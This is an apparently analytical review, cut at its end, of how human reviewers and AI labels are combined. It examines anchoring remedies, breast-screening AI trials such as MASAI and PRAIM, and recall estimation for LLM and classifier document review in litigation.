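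None of the three trials found that having readers judge before seeing the AI's answer made the final labels more accurate. Readers who have already committed to an answer can still be led away from it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiography readers' answers before and after they saw an AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, readers gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one. That is reasonable for a percentage, because a reader can settle on a figure between the two estimates, but this isn't possible with a yes-or-no label.

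Keeping the reviewer's first label may be a better use of it. If the reviewer switches after seeing the machine's answer, the organisation can treat the switch as a disagreement and send the case to somebody else, much as breast screening programmes do when two readers differ. Xu and colleagues suggest getting a second human opinion when the AI substantially changes a first assessment, but none of the trials described here tested this.

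The reviewer's answer can also influence the machine's. Everett and colleagues had physicians paste their own answers into an AI system along with the case, and told the system to analyse the case independently before considering the physicians' answers. The transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. An organisation that wants two independent labels should therefore have the machine label each case before it receives the reviewer's label.

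### Warnings about the machine's errors

A warning is very easy to add to a screen. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using an invented disease. Participants judged whether tissue samples made up of dark and light cells were diseased according to which colour was more common. An AI advised them on 60 samples, and its mistakes all went in the same direction. Participants then classified 25 more without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

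In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some neither. The two figures mean the same thing, but students who read about the errors were less inclined to follow wrong suggestions and picked up less of the bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken and biased also reduced the bias that participants acquired. The third experiment added a group who worked without the AI. People with the AI and a warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

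The result is hard to apply elsewhere because these participants could do the task well without help, so they lost nothing by ignoring the AI. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine loses good advice by ignoring it. In Beck and colleagues' study, for example, the more sceptical workers also rejected more correct figures. The exact wording may also matter less than the first experiment suggests. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which any performance figure, whether it gave the successes or the failures, made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations.

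A warning that contains a number can also go out of date. The heart-sound physicians read that the system was 96% accurate, and they may have kept that figure in mind while the actual accuracy fell to zero. Keeping such a figure accurate requires continued labeling by humans.

### Showing two machine labels that conflict

A single suggestion invites the reviewer to agree. Two conflicting suggestions make it obvious that at least one is wrong, so the reviewer has a reason to look at the original. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, built a procedure on this idea for copying entries from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906:

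1. Two models from different companies read each field, such as a doctor's name or address. If they agree, the software accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, a person looks at the page beside both answers and decides.
3. A second pair of models and a second person do the same work separately.
4. A final reviewer settles the fields on which the two results differ.

Yi tested the procedure on one page of 380 fields, which two people had already copied without machine help. Alone, the four models got between 4% and 14% of words wrong. The error rates were 3.0% and 0.8% after the first round of human decisions, and 0.3% after the final review. People changed 70 fields in one half of the procedure, 100 in the other and 16 at the end, for a total of 186 changes. The last stage is also meant to catch human slips, and one of the two people had accidentally left a whole entry blank.

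The procedure depends on the models making different mistakes. If two models are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the fields, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share e₁ × e₂. Multiplying the error rates of all four models, as Yi does, gives less than one surviving error in about 27,000 fields, but two survived in 380. Both came from unclear print that misled people and models. In one, a line-break hyphen in the surname "Taibout" looked like a faded letter. One pair of models agreed on "Taitbout", so nobody checked it. The other pair disagreed, with "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the person chose "Taitbout". Two wrong suggestions can still anchor a reviewer, because the reviewer may see the task as a choice between them.

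Yi did not compare showing two suggestions with showing one, so it is only a plausible guess that two reduce anchoring. The final reviewer was also one of the two people from the earlier stage. In a larger run of 13,595 fields, people settled 12% to 14% of fields in each half, and the final reviewer corrected 7%. However, Yi had first dropped 150 of the 210 columns, using agreement between the models to decide which to keep. A check of 60 accepted fields found no errors, so by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 5%.

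Sending items to a human reviewer only when two models disagree works better for names and addresses than for yes-or-no questions. Two models that misread a surname will often misread it differently, so a person checks it. If both models are wrong about whether a post is abusive, they must have given the same answer, so the post isn't sent for review.

### Revealing the machine's label afterwards

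People who label thousands of cases miss some labels, and reviewers have nothing to check where a label is missing. Showing annotators the model's labels in advance would reveal some omissions but would also influence all their other decisions. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid that influence at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Annotators decide what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, for example that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. They finish before anyone compares their labels with a model's. A senior expert then reviews a selection of the disagreements, and the annotator's label stands unless there is clear evidence against it.

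Unlike in the judge-first trials, an expert makes the second decision instead of the annotator. The annotator therefore does not have to choose between defending a label and deferring to the machine, and the expert sees both labels from the start. The expert can also be anchored, though the rule favours the human label.

Gao and colleagues compared the company's older, routine labels with the new ones. For eight of the nine categories, the old labels had a precision above 0.9, so the labels annotators applied were right more than 90% of the time. Recall was often near 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female". Some of the missed labels were obvious once the model had flagged them, such as one for an Italian sentence complaining that something did not look vegetarian.

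The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the model and the old labels disagreed, so routine annotators probably miss far fewer than half of all positives. Suppose annotators find 900 of 1,000 positives, and the model finds 80 of the 100 they missed. A sample of those 80 and another 80 that both the annotators and the model found would put the annotators' recall at 50% instead of the true 90%. The company had also rewritten its rules since the old labels were made, so some of the apparent omissions were correct under the old rules.

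The reported figures are not fully consistent either. Chance-corrected agreement between the old and new labels was 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female", where 1 is perfect agreement. At least one of these categories must have had both recall above 0.8 and precision above 0.9, which would make its agreement much higher. The study supports using a model to look for omissions, but gives no reliable estimate of how many there are. It also had no group that saw the model's labels in advance, so it does not measure the effect of the delay.

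### Feedback on outcomes

Most experiments on human review gave participants no chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' literature review and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases and no practice.

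They then compared the results using Vaccaro and colleagues' measure. Without feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.17. With feedback they did better by 0.12, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies that explained the AI's answers, which showed a loss of 0.31 without feedback (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) and a gain of 0.30 with it (−0.18 to 0.48).

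Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback helps people learn when to believe an explanation. This is plausible, but none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and the gain is based on only 24 of the 370 results. Studies that give feedback may also use tasks with clear answers, where people do better anyway. In three studies with results for each case, participants learned over time to side with a more accurate AI if they had information that let them tell it was more accurate.

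Feedback has to give reviewers the correct label soon after each decision. Physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues saw immediately whether each patient recovered, but they kept trusting a worthless classification because their own choice of whom to treat had shaped the results. A benefits officer who stops a payment and hears nothing more learns little about whether the claim was fraudulent. Audit samples can supply better feedback because someone has already determined the correct label for each case.

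### Planted test cases

When errors are rare, reviewers may go for days without seeing one. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, according to the research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. When 2% of X-rayed bags contain a target instead of half, searchers look at fewer objects in each bag, decide sooner that it is clear, and find a smaller share of the targets. They also raise fewer false alarms.

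Reviewers in clinics also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added extra cases to the routine breast-screening work of a 14-radiologist practice, and no radiologist reported noticing. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers there than six of them did in a laboratory session where cancer was common.

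*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software, in routine use at airports, that adds stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of real bags. This makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats. A screener who spots one of these pictures learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

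Laboratory work gives some support for scattering planted cases through a search task. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments on the benefit of doing this, including whether it extends to targets that look unlike the planted ones. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, vision researchers report that most of the other remedies they tried, mainly on baggage X-rays, did not work. A short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback did seem to help people in the low-prevalence session that followed, and there is some evidence that it helps at airports.

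If planted cases work partly by making reviewers more willing to flag a case, they will also lead reviewers to change more correct labels to wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 labels, ten of them wrong. Raising the share of errors caught from 60% to 80% corrects two more. But if the share of correct labels changed to wrong ones also rises from 1% to 2%, that adds about ten errors. This is acceptable at an airport, where it means opening ten extra bags to find two more weapons, but it does more harm than good at a benefits office, where it means cutting off ten more genuine claimants to catch two more frauds.

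Planted cases measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which is useful even if the cases do not change behaviour. About 100 are enough to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. Planting four a day for a reviewer who checks 200 labels a day would provide 100 in five weeks. Keeping reviewers alert may take many more. The extra cases in the breast-screening study raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and the researchers thought this too small a rise to affect how the radiologists read. Planted cases must also resemble real mistakes, including errors of judgement, and staff have to remove every one before anyone acts on it.

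### Explanations of the machine's label

Xu and colleagues tested whether explanations help reviewers spot wrong labels. They gave some participants only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others an explanation as well. The explanation was a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or a few sentences written by GPT-4V, an older LLM that can read images. Among participants from the general public, each kind of explanation raised accuracy more than the answer and confidence alone when the AI was right, and lowered it more when the AI was wrong.

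| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the plain answer. It made people agree with the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong, and this helped overall because the AI was right on ten of every 12 images. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the written explanation would be better than the plain answer only when the AI was right on more than about 58% of cases. Below about 63%, people would do better without seeing the AI's answer at all. Accuracy could easily be that low in selective review, which sends people the cases on which the machine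 is least reliable. An organisation could reasonably hide the machine's label for these cases and have the reviewer decide unaided.

Physicians reacted differently. The plain answer helped them most, although the differences between the formats could be due to chance. Wrong answers did them little harm, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute the physicians' reactions to their expertise. Medical students given the same task relied on the AI more, which supports this view. But the physicians were right on only 11.5% of cases without help, so wrong answers could not have lowered their accuracy much.

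The best result for explanations comes from a study of specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when they saw an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A small average gain is useful to a hospital, but the hospital should check how its own reviewers respond to explanations, especially when the AI is wrong.

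### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Added burden |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | No gain in final accuracy in three studies; in one, fewer physicians always followed the AI | About 9% to 15% more time per case in one trial |
| Warnings | Less harm from a biased AI on an easy task, but still more errors than without the AI | Very little, unless the warning gives an error rate that staff must keep current |
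| Two conflicting machine labels | 0.3% of words wrong on one page; no comparison with a single suggestion | Four model runs, two people and a final reviewer |
| Machine label revealed afterwards | Found omissions in routine labels; no control group | Expert review of selected disagreements |
| Outcome feedback | Better results in studies that gave it, but none assigned it at random | Finding the correct answer soon after each decision |
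| Planted cases | Some benefit in searches for rare targets; false alarms may rise | Making, reading and removing the extra cases |
| Explanations | More agreement with right and wrong answers among the public; a small average gain among dermatologists | Time to read them |

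## Breast screening: machine and human readings combined

In breast screening, researchers have compared ways of combining people and machines on hundreds of thousands of women in ordinary clinics. In the largest randomised trial, they also waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

### Double reading by two radiologists

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe the process at the Stockholm hospital where they ran the ScreenTrustCAD trial. Neither radiologist sees the other's answer. If both call the mammogram normal, the woman receives a negative result. If either calls it abnormal, two radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting, a form of adjudication, and decide whether to recall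 her for more images. If these still look suspicious, she has a biopsy, and a pathologist establishes whether she has cancer.

The trial covered 55,581 women. The two radiologists flagged 4,104 scans, 1,629 women were recalled after the meeting, and 250 of them had cancer. Letting either reader flag a scan reduces missed cancers but produces many false alarms. The meeting removed almost two-thirds of these false alarms, raising the share with cancer from 6% of flagged scans to 15% of recalled women.

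A second radiologist finds many of the cancers that the first misses. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women in Germany. A single radiologist found on average 88 of the 115 known cancers, and two together found 105. That is close to the 109 they would have found if their errors were independent, although the 115 excludes any cancer that both radiologists and the AI missed.

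### An AI as the second reader

An AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan, while people still meet to settle disagreements. To test this, Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI read every scan independently. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to the meeting, so the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
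|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. They flagged 21% more scans for discussion, but radiologists then dismissed so many of these that recalls fell by 4%. In a programme of 100,000 women, replacing the second radiologist with the AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions.

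The fall in recalls is the least secure of these results. When only the AI had flagged a scan, the radiologists at the meeting knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss it. In a programme where the AI had replaced a radiologist, only one colleague would have passed the scan, and the meeting might recall more women. The row for the AI alone also needs careful interpretation, because two radiologists still discussed every scan the AI flagged, though no person would have looked at the other 52,000.

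Lehnen and colleagues kept both radiologists and added an AI as a third reader. Adding the AI found ten more cancers, but it also raised the number of scans sent to the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist caught, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to keep a human reader even when the AI finds more cancers than the average radiologist, as it did here.

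AI can also be used after the radiologists have finished reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, in which 10,889 women had ordinary double reading while an AI ran in the background. The AI flagged 1,345 scans of women the radiologists had decided not to recall. Radiologists looked at these scans again, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine reading. Adjudicators had already discussed four of the 11 cases and decided against recall.

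Of these extra reviews, 63% took less than 30 seconds. Even if every review took the longest time in its recorded range, the total would be about 18 hours, or 100 minutes for each extra cancer. Two or three people took part, so the total staff time would be two or three times as long.

De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 workflows, most of them by simulation. In the main workflow, the AI replaces the second radiologist only when it agrees with the first that a scan is normal, and radiologists still review the AI's extra flags. This would have found the same 11 extra cancers with almost no change in recalls. It would have cut human readings by 31% if one person did each extra review, but by only 19% if three did. About a tenth of the scans the AI received fell outside its intended use and it could not read them, so a clinic would still need two radiologists for those.

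### MASAI: a score that sets the number of readers

Triage uses the AI's score to decide how many people read a scan. The main randomised test is MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden that assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Software called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

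Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
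| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% cut in readings follows almost directly from the design, since about nine scans in ten were read once instead of twice. More surprisingly, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same number of false alarms, 772 compared with 765. The trial cannot show whether this result came from the scores, the marks or the instruction about the top 1%, because all three were used together.

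### What the interval cancers show

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The rate of interval cancers is the best available measure of what screening missed, and it was MASAI's main outcome. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading.

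*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test, which required the upper limit to be below 1.20. But the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, including no change. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

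News articles presented the 12% reduction in interval cancers as proven, including AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* and ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The difference was 11 women out of more than 105,000. At these rates, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%.

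Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes. The counts were 43 and 59, and the 95% confidence interval for their ratio is roughly 0.49 to 1.08, so this difference could be due to chance as well.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. But sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. It rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers do not fall. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of that difference may be chance, and the rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed after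 the two years, or never.

Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. The kinds of cancer that Hernström and colleagues describe are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The number of in situ cancers of the lowest grade did not increase. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers were just found early, because those would be missing from the AI group's later totals.

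### Marks shown to the radiologist

The AI can also mark suspicious areas while radiologists make every decision. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) studied this at a clinic in Córdoba, Spain, where detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women after the marks were introduced. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of other changes at the clinic, and a rise of more than half is suspiciously large. In a controlled study summarised in *ESR Essentials*, AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity only from 83% to 86% and left their reading time almost unchanged.

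In PRAIM, a much larger study, the software marked suspicious areas only after the radiologist had given an answer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every scan. The software tagged about 57% of scans as normal in the radiologists' work list. Its safety net covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these scans normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change or keep the answer.

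Among the 260,739 women screened with AI, the alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists changed their answer for 1,077 of them, and 204 of these women had cancer, although the other radiologist may have flagged some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. Several years of follow-up will be needed to learn how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

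Eisemann and colleagues report 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with about the same number of recalls. However, the study was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for scans tagged as normal but switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group.

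The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to give most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of 8%, and the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The correction is sensible, and it produced almost no false effect when the researchers applied it to a sham intervention, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it.

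### Thirteen studies pooled

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about 1.03 million scans. Screening with AI found about as many cancers as conventional reading (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.07) and led to about as many recalls (1.00, 0.88 to 1.15). When AI was used for triage, recalls fell by 11% and first readings by 44% to 70%. Using AI as a second reader halved first readings, but in two large studies it increased the number of scans sent to adjudication by 270% and 305%. The paper reports that ScreenTrustCAD sent 21% fewer scans to adjudication, but the trial's own figures show 21% more.

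Most of this evidence comes from simulations. Sossavi and colleagues say in one place that all but two of the studies were simulations, and in another that nearly half were. Their descriptions of the individual studies suggest that nine of the 13, with 89% of the scans, were simulations. In a simulation, researchers run the AI on old scans and combine its labels with the decisions radiologists made at the time. If the AI flags a cancer the radiologists missed, that cancer may never be counted, because nobody recalled the woman for further tests.

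This probably makes the pooled detection figure too low. All four studies of real use found more cancers with AI, but only two of the nine simulations did. However, two of the four real-use studies were before-and-after comparisons, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the increase.

The 11% fall in recalls is probably too optimistic. It comes from four simulations in which the AI cleared low-scoring scans, automatically removing any recalls radiologists had made among them. In MASAI, the only real trial of triage in the pool, recalls were slightly higher with AI. Equal detection under triage is also partly a result of study design, because researchers generally chose thresholds to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity.

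### Fewer readings and the time they save

Halving the number of readings saves much less than half of a radiologist's time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, timed 438,484 readings in Norway and found a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41. Even if each reading took a minute, Norway's breast radiologists would spend only 9% of their working time on readings. Replacing one of the two readers with an AI would therefore save 4.5% of their time, or 3.3 full-time posts out of 70.7. Radiologists spend most of their remaining time on recalled women, consensus meetings and patients who come in with symptoms.

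A rise in any of that work can cancel the saving. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour for each recalled woman, so raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would require 4.6 more posts. On their figures, the saving would disappear if the recall rate reached about 4.8%, or if the number of scans at consensus meetings rose by about 110%. A 21% rise in those scans, as in ScreenTrustCAD, would use up a fifth of the saving, but the increases of 270% and 305% would leave Norwegian radiologists with more work than before. Having one person adjudicate instead of holding a meeting would take less time.

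Triage also tends to remove the quickest readings. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Dropping the 57% of scans with the normal tag would therefore save about 43% of reading time.

A programme could also try to automate adjudication. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* describes an analysis of data from 50,000 women, by researchers from Google and the British health service, in which an AI performed about as well as human adjudicators. Total workload fell even though slightly more scans needed adjudication. But if the same AI were both second reader and adjudicator, it would decide the cases where its own reading differed from the radiologist's, without the independent human judgement that adjudication normally adds.

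### Scans that no radiologist reads

In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist looked at every scan. Among the 154,891 scans that the AI classified as normal in PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers and recalled 1,905 women. At two 39-second readings per scan, that is roughly 170 hours of reading per cancer, compared with at most five hours for the extra reviews in GEMINI, even with three people taking part.

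The normal tag may have caused radiologists to miss some cancers. When they read without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software considered normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, but automation bias would produce this pattern. At the higher rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Those 16 missed cancers would still be far fewer than the 204 found after a safety-net alert.

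Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining scans exactly as they did in the study.

A trial in Córdoba has since tested this in practice, running two strategies in parallel for 31,301 women (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). One was standard double reading. In the other, the software labelled low-risk scans normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to cancer.fr (2026), the second strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

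But recalls rose by 14.8% (95% interval 9.0% to 20.6%), too much to count as non-inferior, whereas the simulations had predicted a fall. The most likely explanation is that radiologists with AI support became more willing to recall the women whose scans they did read, which a simulation based on old decisions cannot capture. The increase occurred with ordinary mammograms, while both recalls and detection stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of breast X-ray.

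The trial gives reasonable support for letting software clear the lowest-risk scans, provided the programme can handle the extra recalls. It has not yet shown whether this is safe, because a cancer that both strategies missed would appear only later, as an interval cancer. Hovda and colleagues regard replacing one of the two readers as the most that current European guidelines allow.

### Why screening is a favourable case

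Breast screening suits combined machine and human reading unusually well. A biopsy or later diagnosis eventually shows whether a reading was right, and double reading provides a standard for comparison, with known rates of detection and recall. The radiologists were practised, with 11 of the 16 in MASAI reading more than 5,000 scans a year. A false alarm usually leads to more images before treatment, which gives doctors a chance to correct it. The large number of women screened also helps, because a difference of one cancer per 1,000 women would go unnoticed in a small clinic.

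A result from one screening programme may not hold in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in detection. Performance can also change within a single hospital. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6% of scans, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a software update to the mammography machines may have caused the difference.

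Some programmes already use AI routinely. One is in the Danish capital region, where de Vries and colleagues report that reading workload has fallen by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while detection has risen by about one cancer per 1,000 women.

England is running a larger test first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million study will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) says it will test whether an AI can replace the second reader at 30 sites. British women usually wait three years between screenings, which gives missed cancers more time to appear, and a trial this large could measure a change in interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did.

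## Sampling human labels to find missed cases and correct totals

Breast screening programmes learn about many of the cancers they missed because the women later fall ill and see a doctor. Few other uses of classifiers get this kind of feedback. If software misses an important email in a lawsuit, usually no later event reveals the mistake, so someone has to look for it among the emails the software rejected.

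### Why reading the flagged cases is not enough

Labels on flagged cases show how many of the flags are wrong, but they give no information about what the machine missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two collections with identical flagged documents. None of the unflagged documents are relevant in the first collection, and all of them are in the second. A person who reads only the flagged documents sees the same labels both times and must reach the same conclusion. The only upper limit on the number of missed documents that is valid for both collections is the total number of unflagged documents.

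The same is true of a review band. A random audit sample avoids the problem because every discarded case has a known chance of selection.

Ruling out a small number of misses takes a lot of reading. If a classifier discards 80,000 documents, people have to read about 2,360 randomly chosen ones and find none relevant to be 95% confident that fewer than 100 of the 80,000 are. They have to read about 20,700 to be as confident that there are fewer than ten, and 76,000 to rule out even one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that cleverer designs cannot help much. Any valid audit that always passes a pile containing no relevant documents must read at least 760 documents on average to establish that fewer than 100 are relevant.

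### The discard pile in a lawsuit

In US litigation, each side has to hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests. Lawyers have used classifiers to find these documents for more than a decade, and they check the documents the classifier discarded with what they call an elusion test. Suppose people read a random 1,500 of 80,000 discarded documents and find six relevant ones. That is 0.4%, so the discarded documents probably include about 320 relevant ones. If reviewers found 2,000 relevant documents among the rest, recall is about 2,000 out of 2,320, or 86%.

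This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six relevant documents. The 95% interval for the share of relevant documents runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, which corresponds to about 120 to 700 missed documents and a recall of 74% to 94%. If the team read 6,000 documents and found 24 relevant ones, the recall estimate would still be 86%, but the interval would narrow to between 81% and 91%.

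The 0.4% can also be misleading on its own. If the reviewers had found only 100 relevant documents, the same 0.4% would mean a recall of 24%.

An elusion test also doesn't check the reviewers' decisions. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected. Suppose reviewers accepted 2,000 documents and rejected 4,000, and an expert's samples show that 10% of the accepted documents are irrelevant and 5% of the rejected ones are relevant. Then the team found 1,800 relevant documents, the reviewers wrongly rejected 200 and the machine missed 320, so recall is 1,800 out of 2,320, or 78%.

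Courts do not always require samples from every group of documents. EDRM's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026) describes a case in which both sides accepted a random sample of the documents coded as non-responsive. The plaintiffs also wanted samples of the documents coded as responsive and of those excluded before the review began, but the court refused. A production can therefore have an excellent elusion result and still lack responsive documents that an early filter removed.

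In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a magistrate judge in California held a generative AI tool to the same standard of reasonableness as any other review method, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) attributes LinkedIn's success to the process around the tool, including sampling and validation. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision to mean that a party need not disclose detailed performance figures unless its opponent shows a specific deficiency. This is difficult for the opponent, since the best evidence of a deficiency may be an audit sample that the party hasn't disclosed.

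### A contest between an LLM and a review team

In the most discussed recent test of LLMs in document review, the law firm Redgrave ran two reviews on 45,004 documents from an opioid litigation archive. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that an LLM tool found 88% of the responsive documents, and a 24-person team using an older machine-learning tool found 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and concluded that the two figures are not comparable.

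Both figures come from a random sample of 1,000 documents, of which an expert judged 73 responsive. The intervals are wide, at 78% to 94% for the LLM and 52% to 75% for the team, but they do not overlap, so chance does not explain the gap. The two reviews counted documents as found differently. The LLM's label was enough in one, while a junior reviewer also had to agree in the other. Those reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no process that gave them the final decision could have found more than 66%. When Cormack and Grossman gave them the final decision in both reviews, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the LLM.

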